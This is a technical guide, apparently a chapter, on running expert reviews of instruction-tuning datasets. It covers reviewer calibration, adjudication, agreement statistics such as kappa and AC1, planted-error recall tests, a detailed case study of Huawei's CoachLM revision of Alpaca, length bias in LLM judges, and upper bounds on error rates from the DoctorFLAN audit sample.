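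A lawyer needs to review the licensing, whatever the subject of the data. Lu and colleagues built a training set of about 43,000 legal questions from public forums, removed personal details, and released it for non-commercial research only. Even if a subject expert found every answer in such a dataset correct, a company would still have no right to train a commercial product on it.

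## Running the review and settling disagreements

Even with a good checklist, two physicians may give the same pair different verdicts, and a tired physician may approve a pair they would have rejected that morning. A developer can limit both problems by running the review in a fixed order. The developer first checks the reviewers' credentials, tests the reviewers, and has them practice on shared examples. It then assigns pairs by specialty and has at least two people judge each pair independently. A senior reviewer settles disagreements, and the developer uses the recorded reasons to improve the guidelines.

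Three projects have documented much of how they ran their reviews and settled disagreements. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, built a test of whether AI tutors teach students or just hand them the answers. Shan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, collected 3,000 questions with hidden risks, such as a bullied student asking how to retaliate. Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025), in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, describe how over 50 people wrote and checked about 47,000 instruction pairs for a family of Polish models. Only the Polish project produced instruction pairs. All three show how to organize a review, but none compared its procedure with a simpler one, so they don't show how much each step contributes.

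### Selecting and preparing reviewers

Many countries keep public registers of physicians and lawyers, so verifying their credentials takes minutes. Linguists and many engineers have no such register, so the developer has to rely on degrees, references or samples of work. The Polish project hired its annotators on employment contracts. Most had degrees in linguistics or other humanities, those who handled technical material had degrees in computer science, and all the supervisors had PhDs.

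Licensed physicians know medicine, but they may not be able to find errors in somebody else's answer. Hazra and colleagues therefore gave every reviewer a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight. For the undergraduates who checked whether questions were scientifically sound, five items were sound and five were flawed. If eight had been sound, a reviewer could have passed by approving everything.

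Ten items are too few to separate good reviewers from mediocre ones. If each item has one right and one wrong verdict, a reviewer who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing. Hazra and colleagues added a practice round, in which each student labeled 30 items and had to match the official answers on at least 80% of them. The weaker reviewer would have about a 6% chance of passing both the test and the practice round, and the stronger one would have a 91% chance.

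The practice round was also a calibration exercise, in which reviewers judged the same items and then discussed their disagreements as a group. Beforehand, they studied three worked examples for each kind of risk: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. The Polish project trained new annotators for four weeks, probably because they had to write responses as well as check them. Its style rules covered even the punctuation of bulleted lists.

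There is little evidence on how much such training helps, and the closest comes from scientific journals. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, who received workshops, self-study materials, mentoring or feedback, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. The estimate was imprecise, and the training covered reviewing in general, which is harder to teach than a specific checklist. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that calibrated reviewers do good work without measuring its quality.

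### Independent verdicts and adjudication

Assigning pairs by specialty works better if reviewers can also decline a pair. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge AI models' answers to questions from a flashcard collection for medical students. Most of the physicians worked in neurology departments, but the flashcards were for a general medical examination, so the physicians could choose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Without that option, the physicians would presumably have guessed in many of those cases, and the developer could not have told the guesses from real verdicts.

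Reviewers should record their own verdicts before seeing each other's. Shan and colleagues had three people with relevant expertise judge each question, and also hid the preferred decision of the software that generated it. The majority decided whether to accept the question. If the reviewers thought a question could be fixed, the team revised it and had it reviewed again. A senior expert in the field ruled on any questions that remained unresolved.

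Settling a disagreement this way is called adjudication. In its simplest form, another reviewer casts a deciding vote. Philipp and colleagues gave most questions to two physicians and sent the unresolved ones to a tenth physician, whose verdicts settled 2,537 of 2,770 open answers (91.6%). This high rate does not show that the verdicts were correct, because another yes-or-no vote always breaks a tie.

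An adjudicator can do better by finding out why the reviewers disagreed. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models understand people's thoughts, had two graduate students answer each question independently. Another expert then consulted both students about the problem items before revising or discarding them. Hazra and colleagues had reviewers discuss each disagreement first and sent it to a senior researcher only if the reviewers couldn't agree. The junior or less confident reviewer may give in during discussion, so the developer should keep the original verdicts.

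Like the Thai project, Hazra and colleagues required a written reason whenever a student reviewer marked an item as invalid, wrongly classified or borderline. Shan and colleagues kept each reviewer's verdict and reasons, along with the adjudicator's decision. With these records, a developer can later see whether reviewers agreed unanimously on an accepted item or were closely divided.

Reviewers' reasons are most useful when someone sorts them by type. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* describes a database that expert curators fill with results from immunology papers. When other curators reviewed 97 of these records, they found 192 problems in 72 of them. Of these problems, 8% were typos or duplicates, which software could prevent, and 39% were results that the first curator had missed. A developer who finds a similar pattern in instruction pairs could automate the spelling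 check and add a question about omissions to the checklist. After any change to the guidelines, the developer should also recheck the pairs it affects, because earlier verdicts may no longer stand.

The Polish project relied more on supervision than on independent verdicts. An experienced annotator with a PhD reviewed every pair and gave feedback to its writer, the whole team met weekly, and the guidelines changed throughout the project. This is a sensible way to make the style consistent, but it depends heavily on the supervisors. Pęzik and colleagues found that fewer than 100 well-written emails were enough to teach a model the Polish rules for greetings and signatures. If a supervisor had consistently enforced a wrong rule, the model would probably have learned it just as easily.

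### Measuring agreement with kappa and AC1

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of pairs on which two reviewers give the same verdict. But two reviewers who both accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if each reviewer accepted as many pairs as they actually did but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two reviewers.

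Suppose two physicians judge the same 200 pairs, with these results:

| | Physician B accepts | Physician B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician A accepts | 170 | 10 |
| Physician A rejects | 10 | 10 |

The two reviewers agree on 180 of the 200 pairs, or 90%. Each accepts 90% of the pairs, so by chance both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

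Kappa is this low because errors are rare, an effect statisticians call the kappa paradox. Chance alone gives 82% agreement, so perfect agreement would be only 18 points higher, and the 20 split verdicts take away 10 of those points. If half the pairs had been bad and the physicians had still split on 20, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be extreme in practice. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians checked a language model's labels for 80 health questions. They agreed on whether a label was reasonable 92% to 95% of the time, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one reviewer accepts everything, no matter how often the other agrees.

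The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible verdicts, where *q* is the average share of pairs that the reviewers accept, it is

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - 2q(1-q)}{1 - 2q(1-q)}$$

In the example, *q* is 0.9, so the chance term is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 or a similar measure whenever more than about 60% of verdicts are the same. Almost any instruction dataset worth reviewing would meet that condition.

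For this purpose, however, AC1 can be too high. Two reviewers who read nothing and each accepted a random 95% of the pairs would agree about 90% of the time, with a kappa of zero and an AC1 of 0.90. Their AC1 would be slightly higher than that of the two physicians above.

The low kappa in the physicians' case also reflects real disagreement. Each physician rejected 20 pairs, but they agreed on only ten. If every rejection was correct and the two missed errors independently, each found about half of the errors. The dataset would then contain about 40 bad pairs, including about ten that neither physician noticed. If they tended to miss the same errors, more went unnoticed.

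It is best to publish the full table of verdicts so that anyone can calculate all three figures. Verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, are less helpful. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, the researchers who proposed these labels admitted that they were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the labels don't apply to AC1.

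Even a well-measured kappa can be hard to interpret. Hazra and colleagues report 0.82 for undergraduates, 0.74 for doctoral students with teaching experience and 0.69 for crowd workers with science degrees. The undergraduates checked whether a question was scientifically sound and realistic, while the doctoral students made the more subjective judgment of whether it posed a particular risk to learning. The undergraduates' higher kappa therefore doesn't show that they are better reviewers. The crowd workers did a simplified version of the doctoral students' task with different labels, so the drop from 0.74 to 0.69 doesn't isolate the effect of expertise either.

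Shan and colleagues reported no agreement figures, so a reader can't tell whether their three reviewers usually agreed or the senior expert decided most cases. Pęzik and colleagues deliberately didn't calculate any, arguing that agreement scores suit tasks with a fixed answer, not open-ended ones such as writing an email. Two good writers do produce different emails, but agreement can still be measured on the decision to accept or reject a finished email. Two supervisors could have judged the same few hundred pairs to see how often they agreed.

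### When competent experts disagree

If two reviewers disagree because one overlooked the warning about stopping metoprolol suddenly, that reviewer will usually change the verdict after seeing the prescribing information. But if both have seen the same evidence and each other's reasons and still disagree, they probably have a real difference of professional opinion. Adjudicators need to treat these two kinds of disagreement differently. When Hazra and colleagues' reviewers gave conflicting verdicts on 57 items at different stages, the senior researcher removed 21 that were faulty and kept and flagged 36 that were sound but ambiguous.

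Physicians often disagree when they judge AI models' answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that the rate of agreement depended on the type of case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether responses to health questions met specific criteria. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to messages about mental health.

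| Study | What physicians judged | Agreement between physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short answer to an exam question was correct | 80% to 89%, average kappa 0.61 |
| *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* | Answers about clinical cases | 77% on teaching cases, 88% on emergency-room cases |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a response met one criterion | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases, usually with two physicians |
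| Jafari and colleagues | Safety and quality of mental health responses | Intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.30 |

The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. Like kappa, it can be low because most responses deserve similar scores, so the figure may somewhat understate how much the psychiatrists agreed.

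Still, the psychiatrists disagreed systematically. All three had the same instructions and a calibrated rubric, yet gaps between their scores reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized cultural background. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgment. The results show that calibration does not always produce agreement, though three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is.

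Other disagreements arise because the question lacks context or is ambiguously worded. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of such cases, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the only uncertainty was a real gap in medical knowledge, they split on 13.4%, presumably because they could agree that the answer was unknown. If fixing the incomplete or ambiguous questions lowered their split rate to 13.2%, the total number of splits would fall by about 30%. Borgohain and Mariathas play down the effect of missing context because it explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, but the possible reduction makes it sensible to look for missing information before deciding that two experts hold incompatible views.

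Replacing unusually strict or lenient reviewers would help much less, because removing the verdicts of the seven most extreme physicians changed the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. A developer can measure this inconsistency by sending a few pairs to the same reviewer again some weeks later.

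Experts may still disagree when the request is complete. For example, a patient who had a heart attack years ago, and whose heart now pumps normally, might ask whether to stay on metoprolol. Cardiologists differ on this because recent trials of beta-blockers have given conflicting results. In such cases, the developer has three options.

The developer could drop the pair, which is the easiest choice and does little harm if such pairs are rare. But if the psychiatrists' pattern is typical, dropping every contested pair would remove much of the data on suicide and self-harm, where good examples matter most.

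Another option is to keep both answers as separate pairs. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve disagreement, which could work well for preference data. In supervised fine-tuning, however, if one answer says to continue and an equally frequent one says to stop, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half. The model would then tell some patients to continue and others to stop, without mentioning that cardiologists disagree. Keeping both makes more sense when the difference depends on something the request can state, such as the country whose guidelines apply.

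It is usually best to rewrite the response to state the uncertainty. It could say that cardiologists disagree, briefly explain what the trials found, tell the patient what to ask their own doctor, and warn against stopping suddenly. The Polish project's guidelines similarly require annotators to avoid categorical statements unless the fact is beyond dispute, and to attribute a prohibition to a specific regulation and give its date. Reviewers should use this kind of wording only for real disagreements.

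### Signs that a review is going wrong

Reviewers sometimes anchor on an answer they have already seen. Philipp and colleagues showed their ten physicians the flashcard's official answer alongside the AI models' answers. This saves time, but if the flashcard is wrong, all ten may make the same mistake and agree perfectly. If reviewers never dispute the official answer, they may be anchoring on it. The developer can test for this by hiding the official answer from a random half of the reviewers and comparing the two groups' verdicts. In instruction data, the response can also be an anchor, so for a question about a dose, it may help to have reviewers write down the right dose before they read the response.

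Fatigue shows up as a change in a reviewer's decisions over time. Philipp and colleagues' nine main physicians each had 1,000 questions to review in random order, with five answers to each question. Other projects should also randomize the order. If a reviewer then rejects 12% of pairs in the first hour and 5% in the fourth, the reviewer is probably tired, because the later pairs are unlikely to be better.

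A rubber-stamping reviewer approves pairs without checking them. The signs are an acceptance rate far above that of colleagues with similar pairs, very short and uniform reviewing times, and reasons that repeat the same phrase. Hazra and colleagues' reviewers spent about two and a half minutes on a single question and six on a conversation. A physician who approves a long answer about drug interactions every 20 seconds is probably not looking anything up. But speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, since an expert can reject an obviously wrong answer immediately.

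Experts who judge outside their specialty are harder to notice because their reasons sound competent. Two signs are that they never abstain and that adjudicators overturn their verdicts more often in some subjects than in others. It is unclear how much judging outside a specialty matters. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians apparently working within their own specialty disagreed no less than others, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had reviewed, so they could easily have missed an effect.

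### Planting errors to measure what reviewers miss

None of these signs shows how many errors a reviewer overlooks. To measure that, a developer can take pairs that experts have confirmed as correct, put one known error into each, and mix them with the ordinary pairs. The share of planted errors that a reviewer finds is an estimate of that reviewer's recall.

Medical journals have tested their own reviewers by planting errors in papers, and the reviewers missed many of them. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which over 600 reviewers for the *BMJ* received papers with nine major errors each. They found between 2.6 and 3.0 of them on average, a recall of about 30%. *The Peer Review Process* recounts an earlier experiment in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. Recall should be higher for instruction pairs, because they are much shorter than research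 papers and the checklist covers each kind of error in turn. But these reviewers were experts too, so a developer is probably wrong to assume that an expert finds nearly everything.

Planted errors should resemble naturally occurring ones. Obvious errors would make every reviewer look good, so the best source is real errors that adjudicators confirmed in earlier rounds. The developer should also plant every kind of error on the checklist, because a reviewer might find nearly all the wrong calculations but few of the missing warnings. A single recall figure would hide this difference. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a similar method for research papers, in which the researchers planted ten errors in each paper to match a standard list of topics.

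A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's recall, the share of errors the reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds 35 of 50, the estimated recall is 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. The developer also has to count how many correct pairs the reviewer rejects, because anyone can reach 100% recall by rejecting everything. It seems fair to tell reviewers that the data contains planted errors without telling them where. The developer must label the planted pairs carefully and remove every one before training, or the model will learn from any that remain.

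If recall is too low, adding a second reviewer may help. Two reviewers who each find 70% of the errors will together find 91%, if they miss errors independently. Planted errors can also test this assumption. If 20% of the planted errors get past both reviewers, instead of the expected 9%, the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

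## A complete review step by step: 6,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset

The most fully documented published expert review of instruction pairs seems to be the one Liu and colleagues ran at Huawei in 2023. Language professionals corrected 6,000 pairs from Alpaca, and the team tuned a model on the result. The team then trained another model, CoachLM, to make similar corrections across the whole dataset. The seven-billion-parameter models they tuned are long obsolete, so their scores are only useful for comparing them with one another. But most of the choices the team faced in the review would come up in a similar project today.

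### Reviewers and scoring rules

Twenty-six language professionals from a large international company worked on the project full-time. Seventeen of them, with an average of 11.3 years' experience, reviewed the pairs. Six others wrote a test of 150 questions with reference answers, and three rated the results without knowing which version they were reading. Each person belonged to only one group, so nobody graded their own corrections. But all 26 helped write the criteria, so the raters shared the reviewers' idea of a good answer.

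The criteria cover nine dimensions, and readability applies to both the request and the response. Each gets a score from 0 to 100, and a flaw in an important dimension caps that score.

| Part of the pair | Dimension | Highest score if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Safety | 40 |
| Response | Correctness, relevance, comprehensiveness, readability | 80 |
| Response | Richness (detail and originality), humanization (a warm, personal tone) | Below 100 |
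| Request | Feasibility, readability | 80 |
| Request | Contextualization (background, examples, specific requirements) | Below 100 |

The caps do little to separate serious errors from trivial ones. A wrong date and a spelling mistake both limit a response to 80, and so does a wrong drug dose unless the reviewer treats it as a safety breach.

Reviewers had to keep revising a faulty pair until it scored at least 95. To score that high, a response had to be richly detailed and personal in tone as well as correct, relevant and complete, so reviewers were bound to make many responses longer.

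### The pairs that reviewers set aside

Before revising anything, the reviewers removed 1,088 of the 6,000 pairs. In about 450 of these (41.7%), an essential part of the request was missing or invalid. One request was to title an article, but it included only a link. Another 8.2%, mostly poems and lyrics, would have taken too much rewriting. The rest included requests that depended on pictures or sound, and toxic, sensitive or copyrighted material.

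The linguists set aside the remaining 27.7%, about 300 pairs, because they lacked the expertise to judge them. The published example asks for the chords of an E minor scale, which a music student could check quickly. The linguists were right to decline such pairs, but the project had no specialists to send them to. These pairs made up 5% of the sample, which suggests there are about 2,600 in the whole dataset.

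The study's main limit as evidence about domain experts is that the pairs that most needed a specialist never reached one. The results show only what skilled editors can do with the other pairs. Even in the pairs the linguists felt able to judge, they probably missed some errors that a specialist would have caught. Liu and colleagues did not plant errors to test their reviewers or report any other measure of how many they missed.

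All 1,088 excluded pairs went back into the training data unchanged. That was reasonable for an experiment, because removing them would have made it harder to tell whether the corrections or the removals had changed the model. Keeping them would be a mistake for a developer who just wants a good model. A pair with an invented title for an article nobody supplied teaches the model to make things up, and a reviewer can reject it without knowing anything about the article.

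### What the reviewers changed

The 17 reviewers divided the remaining 4,912 pairs among three teams, each with a leader who checked the finished work. They revised 2,301 pairs, or 46.8%. They changed the response in all of these and the request in 1,079. About two thirds of the changes to requests were to language and layout, and another quarter were rewrites of requests that were impossible or ambiguous.

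| Main change to the response | Share of the 2,301 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Added depth, explanation or further points of view | 43.7% | 1,006 |
| Rewrote unnatural, irrelevant or inconsistent text | 24.5% | 564 |
| Adjusted layout or tone | 23.3% | 536 |
| Corrected facts, calculations or common-sense errors | 6.7% | 154 |
| Other, including safety | 1.9% | 44 |

About 3% of the pairs reviewed needed mainly a factual or calculation fix. The true share of pairs with a factual error was probably higher, because Liu and colleagues counted each response only under its main change. If a reviewer corrected a date and then added two paragraphs, the response would be counted in the top row. Some of the rewrites in the second row also dealt with correctness, and counting all of them as errors would raise the share to about 15%.

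The 46.8% is thus an error rate only under a very demanding checklist. A developer who concluded that nearly half of Alpaca is wrong would badly misjudge the data. The 68% of answers that lawyers corrected in the Chinese legal test could be misread in the same way.

One published training example shows how a revision can both correct and expand a response. The request is to name three natural elements, and the original response is "Water, air, and fire." The revised response corrects this to oxygen, iron and gold, which are chemical elements. It also describes where each is found and what it is used for, in a bulleted list of about 140 words, although the user had asked only for three names.

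Filtering, revising and checking the 6,000 pairs took 129 person-days, or about ten minutes per pair, assuming eight-hour days. At the same pace, all 52,000 pairs would take about 1,100 person-days, or 13 weeks for the team of 17.

### A small gain from the experts' own corrections

Liu and colleagues replaced 2,301 pairs in Alpaca with their revised versions, changing only 4.4% of the dataset. They then tuned LLaMA, the open model behind the original Alpaca, with the same settings as before.

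They compared the two models on four test sets, including the 150 questions their own experts had written. An LLM judge called PandaLM compared each answer with a reference answer and rated it a win, a tie or a loss. It did this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and contradictory results counted as a tie. The researchers then calculated three win rates for each test set, one counting ties as half a win, one leaving them out, and one counting them as wins. The averages below, recomputed from their results, combine all 12 win rates.

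| Model | Difference from the original Alpaca | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 59.9 |
| AlpaGasus | ChatGPT selected about 9,000 pairs | 62.0 |
| Alpaca-human | Included the experts' 2,301 revisions | 64.5 |
| Alpaca-PandaLM | Same data, different training settings | 70.5 |
| Alpaca-CoachLM | CoachLM revised nearly the whole dataset | 77.9 |

Liu and colleagues report that the experts' corrections improved the win rate by an average of 8.4%, a relative improvement that comes to 4.6 percentage points in the table. All 12 figures rose, which is encouraging, but they are far from independent, because each set of verdicts supplied three figures and one of the test sets is a sample from another. When ties count as half a win, the gains range from 1.2 to 4.0 points.

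A gain of this size is still quite good for changing one pair in 23. But it reflects every kind of revision, so we can't tell how much of it came from fixing the 154 responses with mainly factual or calculation errors.

The model in the fourth row used the original data with no corrections, but with different training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). It gained 10.6 points, more than twice as much as the model with the experts' corrections. PandaLM had helped to choose those settings, so it may be biased toward the resulting model. But in *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) also had people compare five models tuned this way with versions that used Alpaca's settings. On 170 questions, the models with the new settings won an average of 80 comparisons and lost 25. A developer should probably spend a few days on the settings before paying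 for 129 days of expert work.

### Training a model to make the corrections

Because reviewing the whole dataset by hand would have been so expensive, Liu and colleagues used the corrections to train a model, CoachLM. In each training example, the request contained an original pair and an instruction to improve it, and the response was the experts' version. They trained CoachLM by ordinary SFT on ChatGLM2, an open model with six billion parameters.

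The instruction asked for pairs that were grammatical and "more specific, detailed with more logical steps". It did not mention accuracy. The researchers kept it short because they thought a full list of criteria might distract the model.

They also trained CoachLM on only the most heavily edited 30% of the corrected pairs, about 690. They ranked the pairs by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "antithrombic" to "antithrombotic" has an edit distance of 2. So does changing a dose from 50 mg to 25 mg, even though that could affect a patient's treatment. The expanded answer about natural elements has a distance of several hundred.

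Liu and colleagues reasoned that a nearly unchanged pair teaches a reviser very little. That may be true on average, but edit distance measures how much the text changed, not how important the change was. Selecting pairs this way probably removed most of the short factual corrections and kept the long expansions. It also left CoachLM with no examples of good pairs that needed no change, although the experts had approved 2,611 of them. This may be why one evaluator later complained that CoachLM gave too much detail on simple requests, such as adding two numbers.

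The choice of 30% makes the results look slightly better than they should. The researchers tried several proportions and found that 30% gave the highest win rate on their own 150 questions, which were also one of the four test sets in the final comparison. But the model gained 13 to 20 points on the other three sets, so this overlap can't explain most of the improvement.

CoachLM then revised the dataset. About 1.3% of its outputs were not valid pairs, so the researchers replaced them with the originals. They also kept the originals of the roughly 690 pairs used to train CoachLM, to avoid leaking training data into the result. The final dataset therefore did not include the experts' own versions of the pairs they had changed most.

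The model tuned on this data, Alpaca-CoachLM, had an average win rate 17.9 points above Alpaca's, a relative gain of 29.9%. It also beat Vicuna-13b, a model nearly twice its size, on every test set. The 29.9% figure and the 8.4% reported for the experts' corrections seem to use different averages, since the method that gives 29.9% here would give 7.6% for the corrections.

It is less clear how much of this came from the experts. Liu and colleagues also built CoachLM on other starting models, using all 2,301 corrections each time, and compared the results on the 150 questions. Alpaca averaged 56.1%. The tuned model reached only 57.7% when CoachLM was built on LLaMA, but 69.2% when it was built on ChatGLM2. Merging the experts' corrections into the data without CoachLM had given 63.0%. The same expert work therefore helped much more when the reviser was stronger.

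ChatGLM2's own answers averaged only 61.8% on these questions, so the tuned model did more than copy ChatGLM2, the model its reviser was built on. The experts' examples may have shown ChatGLM2 what a good answer looked like, and perhaps also what a long one looked like.

### Better answers or longer ones

CoachLM increased the average response from 44 words to 143. The requests stayed about the same length.

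ChatGPT rated every response for accuracy, and the share of pairs it scored above 4.5 out of 5 rose from 17.7% to 78.9% after revision. The three human raters also preferred the revised data, but by a smaller margin. On 150 random pairs, one rater's average score for the responses rose from 71.3 to 74.0 out of 100, still far below the 95 that the human reviewers had to reach. The raters' scores for the tuned model's answers to the 150 test questions rose from 58.6 to 64.3.

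PandaLM, the source of the main results, is a poor judge when the worse answer looks better. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on pairs of answers in which the wrong one was more appealing, for instance because it was longer or more fluent. PandaLM chose the right answer in only 17% to 43% of cases, depending on the test set, when guessing would have given 50%. These pairs were designed to mislead, so the figures don't apply to ordinary answers, but they show that PandaLM tends to err in favor of answers that look better.

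Newer judges have related problems. In Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the longer of two news summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, but only 57% when the lengths were made nearly equal. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long but no better. Three preferred the longer answer, one was neutral, and one slightly preferred the shorter. Four of the five also strongly preferred text with headings, bullets and similar formatting to plain prose with the same content. The Huawei experts often improved the layout of responses, so formatting may have raised the scores too.

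Human ratings aren't conclusive either, because people also like long answers. In a test of spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 12.9% in human raters and 17.3% in LLM judges. The Huawei raters also used criteria that explicitly rewarded richness.

But longer training responses may really produce a better model. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, on just the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca, uncorrected. LLM judges preferred this model to one tuned on all 52,000 pairs, even when the researchers forced the other model to write answers of similar length. People told to ignore length chose the long-response model in 71% of 425 comparisons.

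When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite those 1,000 responses, the fine-tuned model's win rate on another test rose from 3.2% to 6.0%, while its answers became slightly shorter. Rewriting by a capable model can evidently help for reasons other than length.

So some of Alpaca-CoachLM's gain was probably real. It is much harder to attribute the gain to accuracy, since Zhao and colleagues got a similar kind of improvement without fixing any errors. I think most of the gain came from added detail and clearer structure, and some from the judge's preference for both. Separating these effects would require comparing corrected and uncorrected responses of equal length.

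### CoachLM in Huawei's own data work

Huawei later used a version of CoachLM to prepare about 40,000 pairs from real users' conversations before human annotators corrected them. The annotators' output rose from around 80 finished pairs per person-day to nearly 100. After allowing for the annotators' growing experience, Liu and colleagues estimate that CoachLM accounted for a gain of 15% to 20%, which would have saved roughly 65 to 85 person-days on this batch. The estimate is rough because they compared this batch with the previous one rather than running a controlled trial.

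The saving is modest considering how fast CoachLM worked. On a single graphics processor, it revised 1.19 pairs per second, fast enough to get through all of Alpaca in about 12 hours. But people still had to read everything, with good reason. One evaluator found a response with invented content that CoachLM had kept and expanded. The revision made the pair longer, better organized and more convincing, which would have made the error harder for the next reviewer to spot.

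Later methods have tried to control response length. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) uses language models to rebuild weak pairs according to fixed rules, with a final check for irrelevant or redundant text in the response. A rule like that would probably have cut the answer about natural elements back to three names.

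## Checking a large dataset from a sample

One person working at the Huawei linguists' pace of ten minutes per pair would need more than seven years to read a dataset of 92,000 pairs. Developers with that much data usually ask experts to audit a sample instead. A few dozen examples can be enough to show that a dataset is bad, but showing that it is good takes hundreds or thousands. Even then, the developers don't know which unread examples are wrong.

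### The DoctorFLAN review

DoctorFLAN, a Chinese medical dataset, had an almost perfect audit result. Xie, Xiao and colleagues built its 92,326 examples to train a model that assists doctors with 22 tasks, from choosing the right hospital department to planning follow-up care (*Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks*, 2025). Most of the material came from medical exam questions and encyclopedia entries. Medical professionals wrote an instruction for each task, and GPT-4 expanded the original answers into fuller responses.

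Three medical professionals then checked 1,050 of GPT-4's responses against the reference answers, 350 each. A senior expert spent 10 hours overseeing the work. The reviewers judged, yes or no, whether each response was free of factual errors and whether it was more useful than the original answer. Xie and colleagues report 100% correctness and 99.9% practicality, which corresponds to one failure in 1,050.

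The failed response is an overview of facial pain, and the doctor faulted it for having less detail than the reference. It names six of the ten diseases listed in the reference. As published, it also omits the causes described there as most common, including disorders of the jaw joint. It credits its list to "textbook knowledge" in angle brackets, which looks like a placeholder that GPT-4 never filled in. The response still counted as correct, presumably because nothing in it was false. It might have failed on accuracy too under a checklist with an item for omissions.

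### The largest error rate that fits a clean sample

A sample without errors can easily come from a dataset that has some. If a share *p* of the dataset is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen examples are all correct is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,050 examples, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.285%, or about 263 wrong examples in DoctorFLAN. If the rate were higher, a random sample of this size would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time.

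That calculation assumes the reviewers notice every error. If their recall is *r*, they notice errors at a rate of *rp*, so the developer has to divide the bound by *r*. With a recall of 60%, the bound rises to about 0.475%, or 440 examples. A developer can measure recall by planting known errors, but the recall of the DoctorFLAN reviewers is unknown.

The calculation also assumes a random sample of the whole dataset, but the reviewers were supposed to read 50 examples from each task, regardless of its size. *LLMs for Doctors* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists tasks ranging from 769 to 15,062 examples. Finding no errors in 50 of a task's examples shows only that less than 5.8% of them are wrong. In the largest task, confirming a diagnosis, that could be almost 880 examples. If all of DoctorFLAN's errors were in that task, the upper bound for the whole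 dataset would be 0.95%, more than three times the simple figure, even if the reviewers missed nothing.

Sampling each task separately still made sense. Only 2,621 examples give advice on medication, so a random sample of 1,050 from the whole dataset would have included about 30 of them, too few to reliably estimate how often doses are wrong.

The total of 1,050 examples also doesn't match 50 from each of 22 tasks, which would be 1,100. The reviewers either read fewer than 50 examples from some tasks or skipped one task. If they skipped one, the audit provides no upper bound for that task.

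### How the reviewers reached 100%

How the review was run is a bigger problem than the size of the sample. Xie and colleagues state that it was not blind, independent annotation. One reviewer checked each response with the reference answer beside it and was instructed to revise the response where necessary. It is unclear whether the 100% describes the responses before or after revision. If it describes them after revision, it is weak evidence about the other 91,276 examples, which these reviewers did not correct.

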